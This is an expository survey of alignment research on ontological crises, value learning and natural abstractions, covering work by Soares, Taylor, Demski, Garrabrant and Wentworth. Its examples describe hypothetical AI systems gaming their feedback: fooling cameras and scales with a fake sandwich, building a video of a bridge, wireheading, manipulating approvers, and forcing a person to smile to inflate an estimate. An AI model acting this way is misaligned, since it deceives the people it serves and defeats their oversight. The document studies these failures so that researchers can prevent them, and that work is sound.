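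Turner answered that he had not tried to build a maximizer, and that MIRI should not have chosen this problem. He thinks a mind devoted to a single quantity is extremely hard to produce. He also thinks that assuming unlimited computing power leads researchers to imagine agents that search through every possible plan for the best one, a design he considers basically impossible to align. But he did not claim to have dealt with ontological crises. His list of open questions includes the case of a robot that has learned to value being near diamonds and then discovers that it is a program running on a server farm, with no single location.

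## 2016 to 2018: from learned concepts to embedded world-models

Turner's robot would learn what a diamond is from rewards instead of a written definition. Years earlier, MIRI had considered having AI systems learn goals from examples. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this task with image recognition. Programmers can train a system to recognize cats in a video, even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out. Similarly, people could label some outcomes good and others bad, and the system would learn to rate the rest.

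Labeling outcomes doesn't prevent an ontological crisis. In Soares's example, programmers label outcomes by how much diamond they contain and write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in the system's first world-model. The tool finds nothing in a later model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, so the system, like AIXI-atomic, acts on the tiny probability that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere.

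Soares suggests that after its model changes, the system could go back to its training data. It could use its existing method for inferring the causes of its observations to reinterpret whatever it observed when the programmers gave it a label, then attach the label to the new description. This translation would depend on the recorded evidence, which stays the same when the model changes, rather than on a resemblance between the old and new models, as de Blanc's did. Soares considered the approach promising but far from formal. A label might refer to atoms, to a stone or to something larger, so he suspected that the system would need a multi-level model to find the right level.

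### Whether an AI would form human concepts

The method also requires the system to have a concept close to the one the programmers had in mind. Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, examined this in a 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, he reviewed evidence that the brain generates concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI that used similar rules and mechanisms might learn human-like concepts, even vague ones like well-being or rights. He expected difficulties because human thought depends on having a body, on other people and on leftovers from evolution.

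In the LessWrong post *My new paper*, Sotala distinguishes defining a concept from specifying it. A definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, as Yudkowsky's definition of diamond does. Programmers could specify a concept without a definition if they built a system that could learn it. A reader compared this to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it.

Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considers the stronger hypothesis that each learning task and kind of data has an optimal organization, which will emerge naturally. One commenter thought this followed from the idea of an optimum, because there can be only one best solution, apart from differences in encoding, and so good learners should become more alike as they improve. But a problem can have several equally good solutions. Even if it has only one, programmers who can't read the encoding still face Arbital's problem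 of an unknown representation.

Sotala replied that the argument also assumes that the same organization is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that the human brain comes close to it. He thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally. The second might hold for some tasks, since the way people combine sight and touch is close to statistically optimal, but he doubted that it held for recent tasks like abstract mathematics. The commenter pointed out that the brain's visual cortex and many artificial vision systems learn similar filters for the first stage of image processing. That is real evidence of convergence, but filters for parts of an image are very different from a concept of well-being.

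Sotala also suggested forcing some similarity between AI and human concepts by training an AI so that a classifier built from human brain data would recognize them in the AI's internal representation. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2025) found that AI systems still organize the visual world differently from people in important ways. They developed a method that brought the two closer and made the systems more robust. Their result counts against relying on convergence alone, but it supports Sotala's view that training can increase the similarity.

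Sotala's work was a small project, with a recommended grant of $20,000 for a literature review and experiments on human-like concept learning (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, Future of Life Institute website). In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala proposed defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, in the reinforcement learning sense of the term.

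### A sandwich in the room

MIRI started a separate project on learning systems in 2016. Jessica Taylor explained in a talk (MIRI, 2017) that future general AI could plausibly share many qualities with existing machine learning systems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky et al., 2016) set out eight research problems for the project. One of them, *generalizable environmental goals*, was how to make a system pursue a goal about the world rather than about its sensor readings.

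Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A camera and a scale monitor the room, and a person presses a button when there is food. The training data fits the goal of fooling the camera, the scale and the person just as well as it fits the goal of providing a sandwich.

Taylor and colleagues assume that the system has learned a world-model with a set of states. A person places a real sandwich in the room, and the state that the system then believes the world is in becomes the goal state, G. A function φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state *s* depends on how close its list is to that of G:

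$$U(s)=-\|\phi(s)-\phi(G)\|^2$$

Unlike de Blanc's φ, this one does not lead back to an older model. It selects the features of a state that matter for the comparison. The difficulty is choosing φ so that fakes end up far from G. Taylor and colleagues compare three states:

| State | What has happened | Can future observations reveal the difference from a real sandwich? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The system has put a sandwich in the room | There is no difference |
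| B | The camera faces a photograph, a rock is on the scale, and the person has been fooled | Yes, if the system moves the camera |
| C | The system has connected its sensors to a simulated world containing a sandwich | No, whatever the system does |

If φ keeps the features that best predict future observations, it will probably separate A from B. But A and C lead to the same observations, so φ may give them the same list. De Blanc's criterion fails for the same reason with the screen that shows the right end of the corridor.

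Taylor and colleagues propose looking at the past as well. Just before it enters the simulation, the system could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should put this earlier state far from A. Suppose the distance is 10. If C is within 1 of A, the final step into the simulation must cover at least 9. Limiting how far φ can move per step, say to 2, would prevent such a jump and might force C away from A.

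They present this only as an idea worth exploring, and it has at least two weaknesses. A system could enter the simulation gradually, making it slightly harder to turn back at each step, so that φ never had to jump. Slowness alone also does not distinguish a sudden deception from the sudden delivery of a real sandwich. Just before the sandwich arrives, the system could look at the table and see nothing, so by the same reasoning that state is far from G, and φ has to jump when the sandwich lands.

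The proposal has an advantage in an ontological crisis, though Taylor and colleagues don't discuss such crises in this part of the agenda. G comes from an event, so a system with a new model could work out what state the world was in when the person put the sandwich down, and get a new G without translating the old one. It would still need a new φ, so the question of which features matter would arise again.

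### Knowing when to ask

Another of the eight problems was *inductive ambiguity identification*, detecting when the training data leaves a question open and then asking a person. Taylor and colleagues repeat a parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness. A system that could identify the ambiguity would have detected that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and asked a person how to classify one.

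One approach the paper discusses is *KWIK learning* ("knows what it knows"). The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. It answers only if all these hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise asks a person. Given a bright picture of an American tank, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" give different answers, so the learner asks, and the person's reply eliminates one of them. If a learner starts with ten hypotheses that each give definite answers, and one of them is right, it needs at most nine questions, because each reply removes at least one wrong hypothesis.

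The guarantee depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Suppose the user cares about who is driving the tank, and a Soviet crew has captured an American one. If the learner sees it on a cloudy day, both of its hypotheses imply "American", so it gives the wrong answer without asking. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant of KWIK learning that tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for simple linear hypotheses.

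### Pointers to value

Abram Demski began his posts on "stable pointers to value" in 2017. He wanted a way to direct an AI at what people value without giving it a reason to tamper with whatever directs it. Wentworth later took the name of the pointers problem from these posts, as he acknowledges in *The Pointers Problem*.

He first compares three kinds of agent. A reward maximizer has an incentive to wirehead. An *observation-utility* agent judges each plan with its current utility function, so it has no special incentive to rewrite that function. But if the function refers to how much people like a plan, the agent may manipulate them. An *approval-directed* agent takes the individual actions that people would approve of, without planning to increase their approval later. This removes the incentive to manipulate them, but the agent may be less capable than one that plans ahead.

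Demski's sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), applies a similar comparison to environmental goals, using the example of an AI that should build bridges. If the AI learns to recognize bridges from camera images, it can meet its goal with a video of one. Demski therefore considers *model-utility learning*, in which the AI first learns a world-model purely for prediction, then learns a classifier that takes the model's states as input. A video is not a bridge in the model, so the AI should reject it even if the training examples include no videos. When the model changes, the AI retrains the classifier on the original examples. This makes Soares's suggestion of reinterpreting the data more definite, and Demski says it can deal with an ontological crisis without new labels.

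But the world-model also contains the people who supplied the labels, so the classifier could learn "a situation that people labelled as a bridge" instead of "a bridge". The first hypothesis always fits the training data at least as well, and it fits better if people make mistakes. If 20 of 10,000 examples are labelled wrongly, "a bridge" needs about 205 extra bits to record which ones. A learner that weighs hypotheses by length, as Solomonoff induction does, therefore gives "a bridge" more weight only if its description is more than 205 bits shorter than the alternative.

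More examples don't help, because people have to label those too. Asking questions, as in KWIK learning, doesn't help either. If the AI asks about a new structure and a person answers "bridge", the structure is both a bridge and something a person has labelled as one, so the answer rules out neither hypothesis.

Demski suggests having people judge hypotheses instead of examples. For instance, they could classify bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything, since the two hypotheses disagree there. The AI would then have to describe states of its model in a way that people could understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself. A reader was frustrated that model-utility learning came so close without offering a guarantee. Demski also felt that there ought to be some way to explain the mistake to the system, but thought that such failures required a change in how people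 give feedback.

### An agent smaller than its world

All of these proposals assume that the agent has a good world-model. Demski and Garrabrant questioned this assumption in 2018. They contrasted Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete, detailed model of even one possible world. She therefore can't learn by eliminating possible worlds, as AIXI does.

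This is a failure of realizability, and it does less damage to predictions than one might expect. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the hypotheses of a Bayesian learner as experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. If an expert *h* starts with probability π(*h*), the learner gives the evidence *e* a probability of at least π(*h*)·*h*(*e*). Its total score can therefore never fall more than −log π(*h*) behind that expert's, even if every expert is wrong. For an expert that starts with probability 1/8, the limit is 3 bits, however long the learner keeps learning.

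Demski and Garrabrant also warn that without realizability the learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and its estimates of latent variables may be bad. A fair coin can illustrate all three problems if the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6, and starts with even odds between them. Each heads multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tails divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the learner is about 98% sure of 0.6, and when tails are ten ahead, it is about 98% sure of 0.4. A fair coin will produce both situations again and again. Yet the average log loss of either hypothesis is only about 0.03 bits per toss higher than that of the true probability.

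This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts tosses, but an agent whose goal depended on the coin's bias would keep changing its plans. Goals about diamonds or warm rooms also concern latent variables, so an embedded agent can predict well and still be wrong about the things it is supposed to care about. Realizability is not enough to protect a goal either. AIXI-atomic had a hypothesis that fitted all its observations but put the carbon atoms it cared about in the wrong universe.

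Modelling the world is even harder when the agent is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road while the builders, who can see the map, try to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, because the builders change the route in response. Games raise a related problem, since each player has to predict others who are predicting them. Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had given a very general solution based on *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device, and answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. Agents with such oracles can reason about one another, but they still need unlimited computing power.

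An agent might also have the correct laws of physics but be unable to work out their consequences. Demski and Garrabrant accept that in this sense a small agent could contain the right model of a large world. A LessWrong reader of the post likewise questioned whether an embedded agent must lack an exact model. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to each observation, and an agent that can't calculate these probabilities doesn't know how much an observation should count for or against the hypothesis. This is the problem of logical uncertainty, for which MIRI had by then developed a theory called logical induction.

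Another reader doubted that an ideal theory could help an embedded agent. Under many such theories, the agent would search through all practical strategies and follow the best, but this search is itself impractical. A third reader replied that no computer can search the whole tree of a chess game, yet searching a few moves ahead and then estimating the position works well. The second reader answered that one ideal can be the limit of many different methods, so it can't explain why one shortened method works better than another. The chess example shows that an impossible ideal can suggest a useful method, but it doesn't answer this narrower objection.

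### Values in high-level models

An embedded agent can't model its world particle by particle, so it needs high-level models that include things like tables and chairs. Demski and Garrabrant picture several networks of variables that describe the same world with different degrees of accuracy. The agent mostly uses the networks that take less computation, and has to decide when a more accurate one is worth the extra computation. The levels don't correspond exactly, so the agent needs to translate between them, and sometimes they contradict each other. This may be harmless, because high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on how to tell which.

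Demski and Garrabrant treat ontological crises as a special case of this problem, in which the things an agent values are missing from a better model. They think it is fair to say that "everything humans value exists in high-level models only". If the heating agent's utility function refers to temperature in a high-level model, the function keeps its input when the lower-level model changes from classical to quantum physics. Arbital's multi-level maps were meant to do the same for diamond.

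The change does break the link between the levels. To use quantum physics in its plans, the agent needs to know which quantum states count as a room at 20 degrees. This is a map from new states to old ones, like de Blanc's φ. De Blanc had to find φ from the structure of two models, but this agent still uses its high-level model, so it can test a proposed map against observations. It can take a temperature reading, describe the same room in quantum terms, and check whether the map gives the measured temperature. The protection therefore depends on the high-level model continuing to work, so that the agent can use it to repair the link.

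Demski and Garrabrant don't argue for their claim about human values, and it is broader than they need. For a particular goal to be protected, only that goal needs to refer to the high level. Someone who wants a diamond ring has such a goal, but Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer does not, because its utility function counts protons and bonds.

They also leave open what happens to values if the high level itself changes radically. Someone who cares most about the fate of souls and then stops believing in them can't fall back on an unchanged model of souls. Dai's example of people with huge numbers of copies raises the same difficulty, because the concept of a person belongs to the high level. New physics would not help in either case, because the values never referred to particles.

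A LessWrong reader suggested that the agent always keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models alongside it. This keeps the values well defined, but if the agent no longer believes the old model, it may end up like AIXI-atomic, working to benefit a world it has almost no reason to think exists. The same reader pointed out that models need not form a single hierarchy. One might group people into families, another into organizations and a third into ideologies, with none above the others. If a person's values refer to several such models, the failure of one would leave the rest intact.

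### How much work went into each topic

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of 2014 has about a page each on realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, but MIRI's results were spread much less evenly across these topics.

Evidence comes from a grant evaluation in 2016. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked four of its own advisers and eight outside experts to assess three recent MIRI papers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied to the reviewers and gave examples of what he considered MIRI's most interesting findings. His examples cite seven works. The table sorts the three papers and the seven works by the main question each one addresses:

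| Topic | Papers under review | Works in Soares's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Reflection in theorem-proving programs | 1 | 0 |
| Agents that predict one another | 0 | 3 |
| Choice in Newcomb-like decision problems | 0 | 1 |
| Ontology identification or multi-level models | 0 | 0 |

Two papers on logical uncertainty appear in both columns, so the table covers eight works. These were either picked for review or Soares's own favourites, and the sample is too small and selective to show the proportions of MIRI's whole output. MIRI did publish on ontology identification in these years, including Soares's two reports, but those works mostly stated problems, while the works in the table offered theorems, algorithms or working code.

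The result also depends on which categories are used. *Embedded Agency* places both logical uncertainty and the problem of agents that predict one another under world-models. By that classification, five of Soares's seven works concern world-models: the three on logical uncertainty and two that use reflective oracles. None of the five deals with everyday objects such as tables and chairs, or with what happens to a goal when an agent's world-model changes.

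*Embedded Agency* similarly gives little space to high-level models, including ontological crises. They take up about one of its six or so pages on world-models, judging by the starting pages in its table of contents, while decision theory gets about six pages. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles for self-reference and logical induction for logical uncertainty, but they cite no comparable result for high-level models.

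Soares's comments suggest a reason for the difference. He explains that MIRI used logic mainly because mathematicians had already developed extensive theory for representing and manipulating logical sentences, which gave researchers a simple setting in which to study reasoning with limited time for deduction. He also says that MIRI's researchers usually chose research directions by trying to design an aligned AI in theory, perhaps with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles they could not overcome even then, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. Ontology identification was such an obstacle, but it had no existing theory to draw on. One of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers doubted that problems with logical reflection would seriously affect practical AI systems, which would probably reason about their own reliability from the same kinds of evidence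 as people do. Soares agreed with most of this, but thought that a theory of how such reasoning works would still make advanced AI easier to align.

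## 2019 to 2020: the claim that embedded agency reduces to abstraction

Demski and Garrabrant had treated high-level models as one problem of embedded agency among many. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), a post on LessWrong, Wentworth argued that most of the other problems depend on it. He thought that if researchers solved abstraction, solutions to the rest would "probably just drop out naturally". He offered this as an explanation of his intuition rather than a proof.

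Wentworth started from biology rather than from the design of an ideal agent. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he recalls working on the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists describe it as collecting information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But the models they write down are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop, and nobody had a way to derive from them the goals and decisions that biologists talk about.

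### Maps and territories

Abstraction here means discarding information while keeping what some predictions need, and Wentworth's first example is a gas. A litre of helium at room temperature and normal pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, and a full classical description includes six numbers for each atom, three for its position and three for its velocity. To calculate the pressure, a physicist needs only the number of atoms *N*, their average kinetic energy *E* and the volume *V*, because the pressure is 2*NE*/(3*V*).

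Another example is a street map of New York, which leaves out potholes, building fronts and water mains but still lets a visitor work out how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum. Most useful abstractions are inexact. A computer chip treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, but noise in the wires occasionally produces a wrong result. Statistical mechanics was the only field Wentworth knew of that measured abstraction without requiring sharp boundaries.

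An embedded agent's model has to leave things out, because the agent is smaller than its world. Wentworth calls the model a map and whatever it describes the territory, and he lists six problems that a theory of abstraction should solve:

| Given | Find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A way of making maps | The questions its maps can answer | Watching a cartographer to learn what the finished street map will be good for |
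| How a map corresponds to its territory | A translation of questions about one into questions about the other | Turning "How far is Times Square from the Met?" into a distance between two symbols and a scale |
| A territory | The kinds of question a much smaller map can answer | Things with bark and branches usually have leaves, so one concept of a tree covers many trees |
| A territory and a kind of question | The map that answers the questions and leaves out as much as possible | A subway map that shows the order of the stations but not the distances |
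| A map and the questions it can answer | The territories it might describe | All the cities that would share a given street plan |
| Several maps | A consistent way to use them together | Combining a street map and a map of water mains to decide where to dig |

According to Wentworth, questions like these directly address several problems in MIRI's text on embedded world-models, including high-level models and ontological crises. He doesn't work through an example of an ontological crisis, but the heating agent fits his scheme. Its goal depends on a question about its map, "Is the room at 20 degrees?" When it adopts quantum physics, it has to translate the question to the new map or find a way to use both maps together. Later in the post, he asks whether an agent that improves its own map-making can safely translate its goals from the old map to the new one, and whether the old goals even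 make sense in the territory. He thinks this problem is harder, but that much of it reduces to the same list of questions.

However, the list covers only part of an ontological crisis, because all six problems concern which predictions a map supports. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent could use the new model to predict its movements perfectly and still have no way to tell what the programmer had meant by "the second cell".

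### Which theory comes first

MIRI's 2014 agenda treated decision theory and ontology identification as separate problems that researchers could study in parallel. Wentworth instead proposed an order that started with abstraction.

An agent that maximizes expected utility calculates E[*u*(*x*)] for each action, where *x* is what would happen if it took that action. The expectation E comes from the agent's map. Wentworth argues that the map must therefore meet three conditions before anyone can discuss which action is best. The map and the territory must both be causal, so that it is possible to set a variable and work out the effects. Setting a variable on the map must correspond to changing something in the territory. The agent must also recognize which variables on the map represent its own computations and actions. Otherwise, it could not expect a plan made on the map to work when carried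 out in the territory.

By contrast, Wentworth thinks researchers can say what makes a good map without first deciding how an agent should treat copies of itself, one of the main questions in MIRI's decision theory. They could later use the theory of maps to address that question.

Wentworth makes a similar argument about predictions that affect what they predict. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two routes, and each route takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If a navigation app tells everyone that route A is faster and they all take it, A will take 20 minutes and B 10, so the app will be wrong. If it sends each driver to A or B at random, about half will take each route, and the app can correctly predict 15 minutes for both. Prediction is then a game in which the best move is to randomize. But a game needs a rule for scoring the players, and he expected that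 rule to come from a theory of ordinary maps, whose territories don't react to them.

A theory of action plausibly needs some account of maps. The claim that abstraction doesn't need decision theory is weaker, because Wentworth's conditions already settle some disputed questions. He requires a causal map, but an agent that follows evidential decision theory doesn't need one, because it never sets a variable. It needs only an ordinary probability distribution to work out what it would expect to happen if it learned that it was going to take an action. The condition that the agent recognize its own actions raises a similar difficulty. With a causal map, an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill can set the variable for its choice to "ten" and calculate that it would get ten dollars, even if it is certain that it will take the five. But if a copy of the agent faces the same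 choice, someone has to decide whether the agent sets one variable or two, and decision theorists disagree about that. Wentworth's order therefore holds best for the part of abstraction that concerns prediction.

MIRI's functional decision theory recommends that each of two identical programs act as if it were choosing for both. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* (2020), Wentworth tried to derive a similar result by asking when it is valid to describe running code as an agent. Such a description replaces the code's loops and function calls with the statement that some variable takes the value that maximizes some objective. In his account, an abstraction is valid if the details it leaves out of one part of the system carry no further information about the details of other parts. Describing one copy of a program as a separate agent fails this test because both copies have the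 same internal structure, but a single description that covers both can pass.

He then pointed out "huge glaring holes" in the argument. What happens to the two programs depends only on their inputs and outputs, so it is unclear why a correlation between their inner workings should matter to either. The argument also doesn't cover two programs that compute the same function but evolved independently. If the argument had worked, it would have replaced the question "Is this decision optimal?" with "Is it valid to describe this system as an agent with this objective?", which seems easier to make precise. As it stands, the attempt provides no evidence that solutions to decision theory follow from a theory of abstraction.

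### What kind of thing a belief is

Demski doubted that a theory of ordinary maps would be enough for self-reference. In the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he warned of problems similar to wireheading, since a predictor can sometimes improve its score by changing what it has to predict. Soares's agent, for example, switches off the lights so that it can predict its camera images.

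Demski's main worry was that self-reference may change the "kind of thing" a belief is. People who reason only about ordinary facts can treat every statement as true or false. The sentence "this statement is false" can't be either, and some logicians have responded by adopting a different notion of truth. Probability may need a similar revision. A driver who doesn't know how heavy the traffic is could find out by looking, whereas the navigation app randomizes because any single recommendation would become wrong if everyone received it. The reflective oracles that MIRI used for agents that predict one another represent both situations with probabilities, but Demski suspected that the two might be fundamentally different. He added that the same argument might apply to abstraction, in which case researchers who defined it without considering self-reference could end up defining the wrong thing.

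Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He hoped for an interpretation that unified the two kinds of randomness, and thought that discarding information was the key. As an example, he described rolling two dice, looking at them, and then forgetting everything about their total while remembering as much as possible about the roll.

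A reader found a way to do it. If the roll is a 3 and a 5, that pair goes on a list with one randomly chosen pair for every other possible total. The list then has eleven pairs, for totals from 2 to 12, and nothing on it shows which pair was rolled. Wentworth noted that each pair should have the probability its total had before the roll, such as 1/36 for the double 1 and 6/36 for the pair that adds up to 7. The original roll contains about 5.17 bits of information, of which the total accounts for 3.27. The list preserves the other 1.90, so no method could do better.

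The random choices are essential. Only one roll gives a total of 2, so a fixed rule would always leave the same memory after it. Any other memory would then rule out a total of 2. A fixed rule would therefore have to leave the same memory after every roll, and would preserve nothing.

The example shows that a theory of discarding information can require an agent to randomize its beliefs even without self-reference. However, no belief about the dice can change how they landed, whereas the traffic depends on what the app recommends. Wentworth had not shown that one account of probability would cover both cases. Demski conceded that the right notion might emerge from studying ordinary maps, as logical induction had turned out to handle self-reference well once its other properties were in place. But logical induction does this by abandoning the standard Bayesian rules, which supports Demski's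 original worry.

They also disagreed about what kind of agent to study first. Wentworth wanted to begin with a "one-shot" agent, which takes in information, calculates and acts once. People knew that cats pursue goals long before they knew about evolution, so he thought researchers could understand a finished agent before the process that produced it. Demski wanted to study how agents learn. He argued that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to get any single decision right, but it can improve over time. He also noted that Wentworth's own analysis had compared single-celled organisms to gradient descent, a learning procedure.

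The disagreement matters for ontological crises because a one-shot agent has only one model. A theory of such agents could explain how to find a goal in a model without explaining what should happen to the goal when the model changes. Demski still encouraged Wentworth to continue, and suspected that work on abstraction would be valuable in either setting.

### A small model that answers questions about a large one

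Wentworth developed the idea in *Abstraction 2020*, a series of 26 posts supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Only one post has decision theory in its title. He gave a first definition in *What is Abstraction?* (December 2019) and a more polished account in *Public Static* (June 2020).

The definition starts with a detailed low-level model M_L and a class of *queries*, which are statements whose probabilities someone wants to know. For a gas, M_L describes all the molecules, and one query might be whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume 1 cubic metre and the temperature 110 kelvin. A high-level model M_H is an abstraction of M_L for this class if it gives every query *Q* in the class the same probability:

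$$P(Q\mid M_H)=P(Q\mid M_L)$$

The *minimal* high-level model contains the information relevant to the queries and nothing else. A list of the queries' probabilities would be enough, though in practice a more compact model usually exists. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the temperature, the volume and the number of particles are enough.

Wentworth saw that the definition lets anything count as an abstraction of anything, if the class of queries is chosen to fit whatever the map can answer. A photograph of one brick would count as a map of New York for queries about that brick. His first remedy was to look for *natural abstractions*, large classes of queries that all require roughly the same information. He considers these a property of the territory, because the low-level model determines which large classes of queries a small summary can answer.

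One reader objected that the usefulness of a concept depends on the user's goals. The reader imagined agents that want as many DNA strings as possible whose MD5 hash, a number computed by scrambling the string, is prime. A word for this property would be useful to those agents and to almost nobody else. Wentworth agreed, but thought the point less important than it seems, because representing DNA as a string of four letters is useful for a far wider range of goals. This is a good reason to expect different agents to share many concepts. It is less reassuring about any particular human value, which might depend on a distinction that matters only to people.

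Another reader asked whether a summary would still be an abstraction if it were encrypted and the key were the solution to an extremely hard problem. Wentworth replied that he had mostly ignored how much computation is required. He expected that a version of probability theory for reasoners with limited computing power, such as logical induction, would exclude encrypted summaries. A reader of the earlier post had mentioned a related difficulty in game theory, where finding a nearly optimal abstraction of a game typically takes at least as much computation as nearly solving the whole game. Both points matter for an embedded agent, which needs abstractions because its computing power is limited.

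### Information far away

In *Public Static*, Wentworth prevents the cheating by choosing the queries in advance. The queries are about variables "far away" from the system, meaning that the system influences them only through many noisy variables in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail, so the abstraction only needs to preserve what remains.

Stars are a good example. The exact shape of a star the size of the Sun affects its gravitational pull on a star four light-years away by no more than a few parts in 10¹⁶. An astronomer can therefore replace each star with its mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. If *X* is the detailed state of one star, *Y* is anything far away and *f(X)* is the summary, the requirement is:

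$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X))$$

Wentworth extends this to a whole system. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the detailed states of parts that are all far from one another, and let H₁, …, Hₙ be their summaries. He proves that the details of the parts are then independent, given the summaries:

$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n\mid H_1,\ldots,H_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid H_i)$$

Once an astronomer knows the summaries, observing a flare on one star provides no further information about flares on another. This condition fails when stars come so close that tidal forces tear them apart. The condition also makes Soares's notion of "leaky" abstractions more precise. For example, when a window is open, a single temperature for the room leaves out something about the air that matters to a person on the far side.

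An agent that makes plans also needs correct answers about interventions, which are harder to guarantee. Many arrangements of molecules have the same average properties, including one with all the molecules pushed into a corner of the container. Wentworth doesn't expect the usual fluid equations to hold after an intervention that produces an arrangement like that. He suggests a weaker requirement, in which setting a high-level variable means choosing at random among the low-level states compatible with it. This is reasonable for a heater, which can't control individual molecules. It would be less reasonable for a powerful AI that could search for unusual states in which the high-level description was correct but the room was uninhabitable.

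These definitions describe when a summary supports predictions. They don't represent goals, so Wentworth still had to connect them to what people value.

### Values as functions of latent variables

He made the connection in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he called the problem "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". To isolate it, he considered an agent, standing in for a person, that has none of the difficulties of embedded agency. The agent is cleanly separated from its environment, reasons with a causal model and follows standard causal decision theory. The problem still arises, so it can't come from puzzles about copies or self-prediction.

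A model with two variables is enough to show it. Suppose Maria values her brother's happiness, *H*, which she can't observe. She can see whether he smiles, *S*, and her causal model is *H* → *S*. She thinks he is happy with probability 0.5, and that he smiles with probability 0.9 if he is happy and 0.2 if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, a smile raises her estimate to about 0.82 and its absence lowers it to about 0.11. An AI that wants to help her has three options, and she doesn't know which one it takes:

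| The AI's action | Probability that he is happy | Probability that he smiles | Maria's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Help him | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Force him to smile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |

If the AI tries to maximize Maria's estimate of *H*, it will force her brother to smile. But she wants it to help him, because her utility depends on *H* itself.

To do that, the AI has to identify *H*. Its model may represent the activity of billions of neurons but have no variable for happiness. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. The problem includes defining "correspond".

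There may be no such function. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Suppose Maria believes ghosts live in her house and make noise at night when they are unhappy. Her model has the same form as before, with the ghosts' happiness in place of *H* and a quiet night in place of *S*. In the AI's better model, faulty pipes cause the noise. A method like de Blanc's, which looks for the closest match in structure, could pair "the ghosts are happy" with "the pipes are sound". The AI would then repair the pipes and conclude that it had made the ghosts happy.

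Even when a latent variable does correspond to something, the AI may be unable to learn its value from the person. Maria might never find out whether her brother was happy. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system may never learn whether it was done, but they still care. Wentworth later said he reached this idea through economics, where it is sometimes impossible to tell, even in hindsight, who was responsible for a mistake.

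People also value things they never think about. Wentworth compares this to *lazy evaluation* in programming, where a program defines a possibly infinite list by a rule and calculates only the entries it needs. Maria's utility, for example, might be a sum of terms, one for each person in the world. If an action affects only the third person, she has to compare only the third term. An observer may therefore learn nothing from her choices about how much she values the happiness of a stranger they never affect.

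If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses its own, the person's values may be undefined. The earlier post on value-learning sovereigns had also described this dilemma. Wentworth thought abstraction could resolve it for some concepts. "Tree", for example, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different world-model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

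Some commenters wondered why an advanced AI would not solve the problem simply by understanding English. Wentworth answered that even if the AI has a variable that matches what people mean, people still need to identify that variable, or refer to it in some other way, to train the AI to act on it. A later commenter pointed out that language models such as GPT-4 already do roughly what people mean when asked. That is good evidence that AI systems can learn counterparts to many everyday concepts, but weaker evidence about cases like Maria's, where the person giving feedback can't tell a real success from a convincing imitation.

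### Demski's objection to a general matching rule

Demski endorsed Wentworth's explanation of the problem but not the search for a general method of matching models. In a comment on the post, he argued that researchers shouldn't impose a solution from outside, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the preferences of the person the AI is helping. People constantly revise their concepts, often irrationally, so he thought the AI should learn which ways of revising concepts they endorse on reflection rather than copy what they actually do.

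He developed the argument in a January 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, using the example of depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single cause. Suppose people could think of depression only as a hidden condition, while an AI understood all the links between the symptoms and had no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't just convince people that it had cured their depression, or limit itself to their cruder model.

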